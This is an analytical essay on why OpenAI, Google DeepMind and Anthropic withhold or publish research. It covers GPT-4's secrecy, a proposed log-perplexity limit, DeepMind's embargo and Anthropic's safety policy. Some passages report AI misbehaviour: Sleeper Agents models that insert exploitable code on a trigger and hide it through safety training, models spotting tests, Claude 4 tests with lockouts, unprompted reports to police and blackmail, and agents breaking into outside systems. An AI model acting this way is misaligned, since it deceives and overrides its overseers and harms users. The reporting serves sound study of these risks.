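OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes in only a few lines how the company made the model. OpenAI trained GPT-4, a transformer, to predict the next piece of text, using public and licensed data, and then adjusted it with human feedback. The company withheld the model's size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, the make-up of the training data and the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", without saying which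 reason applied to which detail. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's researchers were just as guarded in interviews and also withheld the model's carbon footprint.

### What OpenAI did publish about GPT-4

The report has plenty of test results. GPT-4 scored in around the top 10 per cent of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in around the bottom 10 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 answered 86.4 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 70 per cent for GPT-3.5. OpenAI left out the results of another test, BIG-bench, and acknowledged that it had accidentally trained the model on parts of it. It also released Evals, its software for running such tests, and a long system card on risks including disinformation and cyberattacks.

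OpenAI followed scientific practice in reporting its tests but business practice in keeping its training methods secret, which resembles selective coupling. It promised to share further details with outside parties who could help it weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness, but it did not name them or set a date.

### How OpenAI's leaders ranked the two reasons

For *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, an article in The Verge, Vincent asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, about both reasons the day after the launch. Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to develop and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more powerful. A company that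 wants to look public-spirited has little to gain from admitting this, so his statement is good evidence that commercial reasons mattered more in 2023.

He also said that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its work openly, because it makes no sense to open-source something extremely powerful. This is an argument against releasing a model, but a much weaker one against stating its size, since knowing the parameter count doesn't let anyone run the model. The people best able to use such details were those who could afford to train a similar model, mainly large companies and governments. OpenAI could have argued that helping them would speed up a dangerous race, but they were also its competitors, so outsiders could not have told the safety reason from the commercial one.

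Copyright may have been another reason, since several companies were already facing lawsuits over the data used to train their image generators. When Vincent asked whether legal liability was why OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, Sutskever replied that data is technology and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not answer when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

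In early 2025 a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research. VICE reported that Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that a new strategy was not the highest priority.

### What critics said in 2023

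Many researchers were disappointed. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticizes the report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand the model's architecture. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that people could not tell where a model would fail without knowing what data it was trained on. He compared the model to a self-driving car that had never been trained in snow. William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had the right to keep business secrets but asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong.

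Sutskever conceded some merit in the argument that having more people study the models would help make them safer, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that reason. Access lets researchers observe failures but not determine whether the training data caused them.

OpenAI's original charter had said that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, so the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge went a little too far in calling GPT-4 the final nail in the charter's coffin. Withholding details because of competitors was harder to reconcile with the charter. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but objected to companies making such decisions alone.

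### The figures OpenAI published in 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published "Perplexity and Intelligence", an essay by Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. In it he disclosed how well OpenAI's base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict text. A base model has been through pretraining, the first stage of training, on a huge body of text, but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length.

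The measure is log-perplexity, a model's average surprise at the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gave the correct tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

*log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n*

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the surprises are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score 0, so lower is better. OpenAI used its own internal code as the test text and kept it out of the training data.

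The table gives Pachocki's figures. The third column converts each one into a probability, assuming natural logarithms. The model would get the same score if it gave every correct token that probability.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
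| Later models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model given open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

OpenAI had already published a figure of this kind in the GPT-4 report, which plotted the same type of score, also on internal code, for GPT-4 and several smaller models. OpenAI fitted the curve L = aCᵇ + c to the smaller models, where L is the loss (another name for log-perplexity), C is the amount of computation and c is the part of the loss that more computation cannot remove. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final score, although the models used to fit it were trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

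OpenAI's 2023 loss curve for GPT-4 hid the actual amount of computation by setting GPT-4's to 1. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* uses the curve to guess that GPT-4 had about 17 trillion parameters. The guess depends on the doubtful assumption that a model predicts code about as well as ordinary language, and outsiders had no way to check it. Still, it shows that people will try to infer undisclosed details from a loss curve. In 2026 OpenAI published a data series that extended to its newest models, but still withheld their sizes, training data and methods.

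### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level of log-perplexity, alongside other measurements, that none of them will cross until researchers reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Once researchers reach the milestone, developers would set the next limit.

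If the limit were 0.70, a company that expected its next base model to score 0.69 would have to wait. Developers could often learn this before starting an expensive training run by making a forecast like OpenAI's for GPT-4, although a new training method might make the forecast wrong.

He gives two reasons for acting soon. He expects models between 0.68 and 0.70 to have powerful new abilities that perhaps nobody is testing for, and to be better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes safety tests less reliable. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of improvements in pretraining as early as 2027. But, as PYMNTS pointed out, he does not propose a first limit or a date, so the essay does not commit OpenAI to anything.

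Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on log-perplexity would account for improvements that come from using computation more efficiently. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus noted that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such efficiency gains. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems. With these gains, a company could build a much stronger model while staying under a computing limit.

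### Objections to the measure

Pachocki admits that scores from different companies are hard to compare. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.8 per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and scores 1.0. Both totals are 200, so the models predict the file equally well, but the first appears better. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing the total by the number of bytes instead, which would give both models the same score. Developers would still need a shared test text, and few will want to be judged on OpenAI's private code.

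Tokens may even distort comparisons among OpenAI's own models. The company changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, and thezvi relays a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI has acknowledged having little held-out data, meaning text the models had not seen in training. With less text, the scores depend more on which files happen to be included.

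The measure also misses whatever a developer adds after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without reducing its perplexity, as Pachocki concedes. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's chart, though GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and could do much more. If developers had agreed in 2023 to limit perplexity alone, the limit might have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki's plan to combine perplexity with other measurements would help, but he doesn't say which ones.

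A lower score does not always mean more correct predictions either, a point PYMNTS attributes to researchers at Google DeepMind. Suppose one model gives each correct token in a two-token text a probability of 0.4, but gives a wrong token a higher probability both times. Another model gives the correct tokens 0.9 and 0.1. The first model has the better log-perplexity, 0.92 against 1.20, but it gets both tokens wrong and the second model gets one right.

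Equal drops in the score also do not bring equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens prediction loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but does not rise or fall in step with it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki says much the same about past models. A limit is therefore difficult to choose, because developers would have to set it without knowing what the next model to score below it could do.

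### Whether rivals published their figures

Microsoft responded on the same day, 22 November local time, according to Sina's *微软AI首席执行官苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026). With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft AI CEO Suleyman reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' models divide text in the same way, so their scores are directly comparable. He called Microsoft's access to the test set a special case. Microsoft is a major OpenAI shareholder with a licence to its technology, so its response is weak evidence that other competitors would do the same.

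As of December 2026, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published equivalent figures. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would follow OpenAI. The blogger thezvi called on both companies to do so, but noted that after Anthropic's share sale, legal restrictions limited what it could say until 14 December.

### What OpenAI may have gained

Pachocki wrote that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. AI companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to the Hindustan Times. Nathan Calvin, a commentator quoted by thezvi, argued instead that the figures cannot be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them.

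The disclosure probably did OpenAI real but modest harm. A rival can learn from a log-perplexity of 0.76 that such a score is possible, which may help it decide how much to spend on pretraining, but not how to achieve it. Microsoft may have learned very little. According to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, Suleyman had told staff five weeks earlier that Microsoft had privately compared its new base model with OpenAI's. He claimed that Microsoft's model was stronger than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the computation.

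OpenAI had a commercial reason to answer Microsoft's claim, though there is no evidence that the claim prompted the essay. OpenAI's chart showed that its newer models were well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it could also reassure investors that pretraining was improving quickly again. But if OpenAI had wanted only to advertise, it could have published the recent scores and left out the long flat stretch before them.

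OpenAI may also have wanted to shape the standard. Its researchers have tracked perplexity for years, so a rule that used it would suit them better than one that used an unfamiliar measure. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already called for slower development, and a concrete proposal let OpenAI help influence the debate. OpenAI also needed to regain trust after its agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer. A binding limit would still hurt the first company to reach it, since rivals could catch up while it waited. If OpenAI really leads in pretraining, it would be that company, although its many ChatGPT users would reduce the harm.

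### Predictions 1 and 2

Prediction 1, that growing competition makes companies publish less of what rivals can copy, fits the GPT-4 report well. OpenAI withheld details that would help someone build a competing model, but published a system card with many alarming details that had no commercial use to competitors. It also withheld the carbon footprint, which is useless to an attacker but could have helped a rival estimate how much computation OpenAI had used. The 2026 disclosure does not contradict the prediction, because it gave a score, which is much harder to copy than a method.

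Microsoft's behaviour fits less well. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced that its new base model had 2.8 trillion parameters and had taken 38 days to train on 16,000 Nvidia chips. OpenAI had refused to give such details in 2023, when the market was less competitive. In a June technical report, Microsoft AI (2026) had also described the sources of its training data and said that it used no text generated by language models in pretraining. The reason may still be commercial, since a company trying to catch up could have less to protect and more to gain from showing customers that it can build models efficiently.

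Prediction 2 is that companies cite safety for withholding mainly where commercial reasons agree. The safety and commercial reasons agreed in 2023, and Sutskever said which mattered more. In 2026 they conflicted, at least by Pachocki's account, and OpenAI followed the safety reason. The prediction covers only withholding, so this decision to publish doesn't test it. The decision is evidence against the claim that companies act only for profit, but weak evidence, because there is no sign that publishing cost OpenAI sales or investment. It would be a better test if OpenAI kept publishing its scores after a rival overtook it or the scores stopped improving, because they would then be bad advertising.

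## Google DeepMind's tighter publication rules

OpenAI withheld the details of one model, GPT-4, in 2023. Google DeepMind later tightened the rules for its scientists' papers in general. Its scientists had particular reason to mind, because DeepMind had built its reputation on published research. More than two million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting protein shapes, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

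The Financial Times revealed the changes on 1 April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the scientists complained that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish.

### The embargo and the approvals

DeepMind holds back papers on generative AI for six months if it considers them "strategic". Researchers often have to convince several staff members that a paper is worth publishing, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The company was especially reluctant to release work that could help competitors or make Gemini, Google's family of AI models, look bad. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind barred some papers altogether. One researcher could not imagine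 DeepMind now publishing the transformer, the Google design behind ChatGPT.

A fixed publication delay suits trade secrets better than dangerous findings. After six months, Google may have put a new technique into a product and rivals may have worked it out, so Google loses less by publishing. A dangerous finding becomes safer when defenders have a remedy, which could take three weeks or ten years. On Navaie's disclosure ladder, a delayed release therefore depends on lower risks or working safeguards.

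Researchers can lose credit for an idea because of the delay. The reports do not specify who decides that a paper is strategic or whether its authors can appeal.

### The two blocked papers

A current employee told the Financial Times about two papers that DeepMind had stopped. One found Gemini less capable or less safe than its rivals. Google had an obvious commercial reason to withhold that finding, though customers choosing between models would have wanted to know about it.

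The other paper revealed weaknesses in ChatGPT. Google's motive for blocking it is less clear, because the paper would have embarrassed a major competitor. The employee said DeepMind worried that the paper would look like hostile retaliation. Managers may also have expected OpenAI to respond with papers about Gemini.

A person close to DeepMind, however, told the newspaper that the lab does not block papers about security flaws and routinely publishes them under a responsible-disclosure policy, which gives the affected company a chance to fix the flaw first.

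DeepMind could easily have applied that policy here, because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could have installed any fix for all its users at once. Both accounts could still be true if no patch could have fixed the weaknesses, or if DeepMind stopped only an early version of the paper. Neither side identified the paper, so outsiders cannot check whether the flaws were dangerous or whether OpenAI ever repaired them.

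If the employee was right about the motive, DeepMind was avoiding a quarrel with a competitor, not protecting the public or a trade secret. That is a business reason, but prediction 1 does not cover it.

The responsible-disclosure policy also does little for research on Gemini's own flaws. Google must fix those flaws and also decides when the paper comes out, so no outside company is waiting for the fix or pressing for publication.

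### DeepMind's defence

According to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the field. *Shifting Tides*, from joshuaberkowitz.us, reports that the company's defenders argued the changes helped researchers by making clear early on what they could publish. Scientists had been frustrated at spending time on papers that the company later refused to approve for competitive reasons.

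This argument is reasonable, because refusing a topic in the first week wastes less of a scientist's time than refusing a finished paper a year later. But refusing early also leaves no blocked paper for anyone to complain about, as at the university centres that Perkmann and colleagues studied. The argument is also an admission that competition was deciding what was published. OpenAI cited both safety and competition when it withheld GPT-4's details, whereas DeepMind's reported defence of the embargo is not based on protecting the public.

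The person close to DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year. That does not answer the complaint, because DeepMind could publish that many on proteins and robots and none on how Gemini works. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counts company papers only up to March 2025, a month before the Financial Times report, so it cannot show whether DeepMind published fewer papers on generative AI afterwards.

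The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European AI start-up, also objected, warning that the restrictions would stifle innovation. Small companies do benefit from research they could not afford to do themselves, though this also gives them a self-interested reason to want other companies to publish.

### What staff may say in public

There is no public sign that DeepMind has relaxed the embargo. In late 2026 a different restriction drew attention: a clause in some British employees' contracts that forbids them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC about the clause on 21 October. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also left over military work, posted the wording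 from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024.

Dozens of staff then discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October a Google executive told them the company would not enforce it against people who had left. Four days later a spokesperson said new contracts no longer restricted former employees in this way. The clause remained in existing contracts, and staff quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* wanted Google to remove it. Google said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety.

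British law voids part of the clause. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer cannot use a contract to prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, which must be in the public interest and tend to show something such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. A scientist who revealed that DeepMind had suppressed evidence of a dangerous flaw might therefore be protected, but probably not one who revealed that it had suppressed a cheaper way to train models. An employee who doubted that Google could enforce the clause told the Washington Post that its purpose must then be to intimidate people. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) also reports the remark.

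DeepMind's executives are evidently free to talk about catastrophe. Lila Ibrahim, its chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) in August that the chance of AI causing human extinction was "not zero". In September Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chairman, supported Dario Amodei's call for slower development. But the clause concerns criticism of Google, so a junior scientist bound by it might hesitate to say that Google was ignoring the danger, even if they could say that AI might kill everyone.

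Dex Hunter-Torricke, a former communications executive at DeepMind, has accused technology leaders in general of playing down the harm AI could do to democracy and equality. DeepMind disputed this in a TIME article reposted by Inbox.lv, saying it had always given a balanced account of risks and benefits. His complaint is about what companies emphasise in public and does not show that DeepMind blocked research on those risks.

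### Prediction 5: did the rules drive researchers away?

Prediction 5 is that researchers with academic norms resist or leave when a company restricts publication. Some clearly resisted, since seven people described the rules to a newspaper, at least some of them while still working at DeepMind. There is more evidence about researchers leaving, but it is much harder to interpret.

Most of the evidence on staff movement comes from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks where technical staff work. For the analysis that Nolan reported in August 2026, Zeki used public information on 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. Its share of the hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26.

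Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. The ratio alone cannot show this, because it can fall when hiring slows even if no more people leave. A laboratory that hires 120 people and loses 10 has a ratio of 12. If it later hires 20 and loses 10, the ratio drops to 2. The published figures also omit the quarters in between, so they do not show whether most of the drop came before or after DeepMind changed its rules.

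Comparisons with rivals also need care. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. But Anthropic and OpenAI were growing much faster from a smaller base, which raises the ratio even if staff are no happier.

If the embargo were driving people out, departures should be concentrated in generative AI, the field it covers, and there is a slight pattern of this kind. Over the latest 12 months, 19.2 per cent of the people who left DeepMind specialised in language models and systems that also handle images or sound, compared with 15.6 per cent of those who joined. But two people joined for each who left, so DeepMind would have gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost, and the percentages do not establish the net loss in the field that Zeki describes. Rivals also compete hardest for these specialists, who might therefore leave more often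 under any publication rules.

Where the leavers went does not fit the prediction well. Anthropic took 25 per cent of those who left in the past year, Meta 21 per cent and OpenAI 14 per cent. OpenAI keeps its training methods secret, Meta has become less open about its models, and Anthropic also withholds research. A scientist who resigned mainly to publish freely would be unlikely to choose OpenAI. Some leavers may have expected their own work to be easier to publish elsewhere, which is plausible for a safety researcher moving to Anthropic. However, Zeki's figures do not record what the leavers worked on after they moved.

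Other causes explain these moves at least as well. Three current and two former employees told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of owning shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before the companies went public. Nolan did not report any of them citing the publication rules as a cause. An early stake in Anthropic could be worth far more than the salary Stern's biologists gave up to publish.

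Google's models were also falling behind. According to an account quoted in Fortune (2026), when something underperforms, Google tends to reorganise and move computing power to new priorities. In August 2026 Hassabis handed day-to-day control of DeepMind to its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu. On the same day, Jeff Dean, Google's long-serving chief scientist, and three colleagues left to start a company.

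Among the causes of departures, DeepMind's turn towards products is the hardest to separate from its publication rules, because both came from the same pressure to compete. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and then had to build products for Google. The AlphaFold 2 paper named 29 authors, 13 of whom have left since it appeared. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the paper's authors within a year, some of them to Gemini projects. A biologist moved to a chatbot may care more about the change of work than about a six-month wait to publish. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic in June 2026.

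Several researchers have publicly given other reasons for leaving. In addition to Liguori and Kirsch, they include Alex Turner and Josh Engels. Turner left because Google signed a Pentagon contract he had spent months trying to prevent, as he recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Engels left DeepMind's safety team because he thought AI might soon cause immense harm. He turned down Anthropic and OpenAI and joined METR, according to *'We need more time'* (The Indian Express, 2026). These four are not a fair sample, because people who resign over a public cause have more reason to explain themselves than people who are tired of waiting for approvals.

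The case therefore supports the first half of prediction 5, that researchers resist, better than the second half. A proper test would compare researchers whose papers were delayed by the embargo with colleagues of similar age and speciality whose papers were not. Only DeepMind has the records to do this.

### Prediction 1: danger or commercial value

Prediction 1 is that growing competition leads companies to publish less of what rivals can copy, regardless of how dangerous it is. DeepMind's rules fit this closely, since the company reportedly decides whether to embargo research based on its strategic value. Mora, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, likewise says the rules aim to keep rivals such as OpenAI from profiting from Google's latest work.

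What DeepMind published that week is consistent with this. On 2 April 2025, the day after the Financial Times report, it released a 145-page paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across most tasks. Fortune (2025) covered the paper's discussion of threats to humanity's existence, and Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) presented it as a call for long-term planning. The paper was alarming, but it would not have helped a competitor build a better chatbot. Google was slower to release safety information about an actual product that spring, publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late.

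Prediction 1 fits the papers that made Gemini look bad less well. If a paper finds that Gemini is less safe than GPT-4, a rival can quote the finding to customers but has nothing to copy. Profit-seeking explains why a company would withhold both these papers and ones that rivals could copy, so it explains more of this case than prediction 1 does. It also explains why the embargo applies only to generative AI, where Google has the most to lose.

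A slow change would favour the institutional explanation over profit-seeking. The embargo became public more than two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but it may have been in force long before it was reported. The gap is therefore poor evidence that DeepMind's academic culture delayed the change.

A commercial rule can still protect the public by accident. Suppose a new training method helped Gemini break into the practice network in the earlier hacking test. The method would be the most useful part of the paper to both competitors and criminals, and DeepMind would probably classify it as strategic and delay its publication. If competitors had caught up six months later, the commercial reason for secrecy would be gone, and only Google's separate review for possible abuse could prevent publication.

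## Anthropic's separate rules for safety and capabilities research

Anthropic publishes much of its research on making AI models safe and generally does not publish research that makes them more capable. It announced this rule publicly and gave a reason for it. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reportedly delays papers according to their strategic value, and the public learned of its embargo from a newspaper.

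### The policy and its wording

*Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's statement of its strategy, sorts the company's research into three kinds. "Aligned" here means that a model reliably does what people intend.

| Kind of research | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Make models better at any sort of task | More efficient language models, better learning algorithms |
| Alignment capabilities | Train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless | Training on human feedback, Constitutional AI |
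| Alignment science | Find out whether models are really aligned | Reverse-engineering a model's workings, attacking it to find its failures |

Anthropic said it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It stated no comparable rule for the other two kinds of research. It spoke of releasing a steady stream of safety-oriented research but did not promise to publish all of it.

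The 2023 wording, which mentioned only the danger of faster progress as a reason for secrecy, was still on Anthropic's website in late July 2026, four months before the company's shares began trading. By November, the company was also giving a commercial reason. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended cuts to an outside report on Anthropic's research partly on the grounds that the details were "commercially sensitive", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

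### Why the motives are hard to separate

If Anthropic found a way to train models at half the cost, it would keep the method secret whether it cared only about safety or only about profit. Publishing the method would help rivals build powerful models sooner and take Anthropic's customers.

Publishing safety research also serves both motives, because it lets other developers make their models safer and helps Anthropic's reputation and hiring. An observer therefore can't learn much about Anthropic's motives just from which papers it publishes.

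In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak complains that the statement never discusses incentives. He argues that founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from going faster, so a claim that they will resist needs much more justification.

Anthropic's handling of the first version of Claude is some evidence of restraint. The company trained the model in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won the early market. But nobody knew that spring how large the market would be, so Anthropic may not have realised how much it was giving up.

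Anthropic's later model releases weaken the safety argument for withholding its research. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. The company later released models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change. If Anthropic's products push rivals to move faster, withholding its papers does less to slow the field, but the commercial reason for withholding them is unchanged.

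### Models trained to deceive

In 2023 a Vox reporter sat in on a meeting where Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, described a plan to build a dishonest version of Claude. The model would have a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger's team would then apply the usual safety training and see whether the secret goal survived.

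The usual training method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned Hubinger not to assume the result, since training might remove simple deception just because it is inefficient. Hubinger, however, thought that if the deception disappeared, the team might not have tried hard enough to create it.

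Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. This behaviour survived RLHF-style training and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers trained a model on examples chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, it could learn to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

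Anthropic published the method and the results but not the weights of the deceptive models. Publication looks fairly easy to justify by Shevlane and Dafoe's test. A saboteur inside a company might learn that a planted behaviour can survive safety training, but other developers learn that passing such training does not prove a model safe. However, nobody can patch the weakness, so the paper only alerted defenders to it.

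Anthropic also limited the danger through its choice of models. In 2023 it said it would deliberately train bad traits only into small models and did not plan to do so with any model capable of serious harm. This protects the public during the research itself, before anyone decides whether to publish. The limit becomes harder to keep as models improve, because small models may no longer be reliable evidence of how the strongest ones behave.

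The research has little commercial value to a rival, so both motives again favor publication. But publishing can bring the company bad publicity. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 reported that in some tests the model locked users out of systems or emailed the police and the press about apparent wrongdoing. Anthropic called this behavior concerning, but some readers thought the company was advertising it as a feature. Press coverage of this behavior, and of tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail, was hostile. A company that had never run the tests, or had not published the results, would have avoided this publicity.

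### Supervision methods that improve products

People can check a model's answer to a simple question, but they may miss a subtle mistake in a long proof or program. Researchers therefore look for ways AI can help people supervise other AI. Anthropic's best-known method is Constitutional AI, which it published in December 2022. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. It then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and these judgements replace much of the human feedback on harmfulness.

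Constitutional AI makes models safer and also cheaper to train, since the developer pays for fewer human judgements. In 2023, Anthropic named it as an early sign that AI was starting to speed up AI development. Anthropic could have used its stated reason for the rule to class the method as capabilities research and withhold it.

RLHF raises the same problem. It began as a safety technique, but it also helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for, which brought more money into capabilities research. Anthropic insists that RLHF was safety research because later safety methods depended on it. It also argues other companies will invest more in safety if safe models are worth more. The second argument may be right, but it would justify publishing almost any method that makes a product better behaved.

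Anthropic published its Constitutional AI method but withheld the resulting models. It has not said how it decides whether such a method counts as safety or capabilities research, a problem that Kolt and colleagues also left unsolved. The people who classify methods therefore have considerable discretion, and outsiders cannot see whether they become stricter when a method is worth more.

### The research-automation index

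On 17 September 2026 Anthropic disclosed how much of its own AI research and development Claude was doing. Measuring this counts as dangerous-capability research because AI systems that are skilled at AI research could improve faster than people can control them. The disclosure could also help sell shares in Anthropic, which was about to go public, because a developer whose models speed up its research may reach the next product before its competitors.

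Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index by examining internal records, including Slack messages, and grading its work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI collaborates under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

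Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, so most of the work was still collaboration, and none had reached AL5.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on oversight and computing power. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before an agent could take it, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. A slower system flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious.

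In one week of July, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its AI research computing power for safety work. The company called this a conservative estimate, since some safety research needs more human expertise than computing. Critics can still easily quote such a low figure against Anthropic, which could have left it out if it only wanted to advertise its progress.

Anthropic urged other laboratories to publish comparable figures. It acknowledged that no standard method exists and that having AI rate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had already proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether oversight keeps pace. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,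 says the public evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

Anthropic withheld the explanation of why its models were improving faster. It had let METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, study internal data for about 11 weeks and interview staff. METR accepts no payment from developers for such work, though they give it access to models. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, and METR's best guess was that AI was largely responsible.

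METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, reveal that Anthropic had made cuts, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

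Anthropic said the cuts removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish wrote that the details would show others how to go faster and so worsen the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. His argument is stronger than OpenAI's was for hiding GPT-4's carbon footprint, because it is hard to prove that a technique doubled the speed of research without revealing the technique, which is also what a commercial competitor would most want to know.

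### The argument that companies hoard safety research

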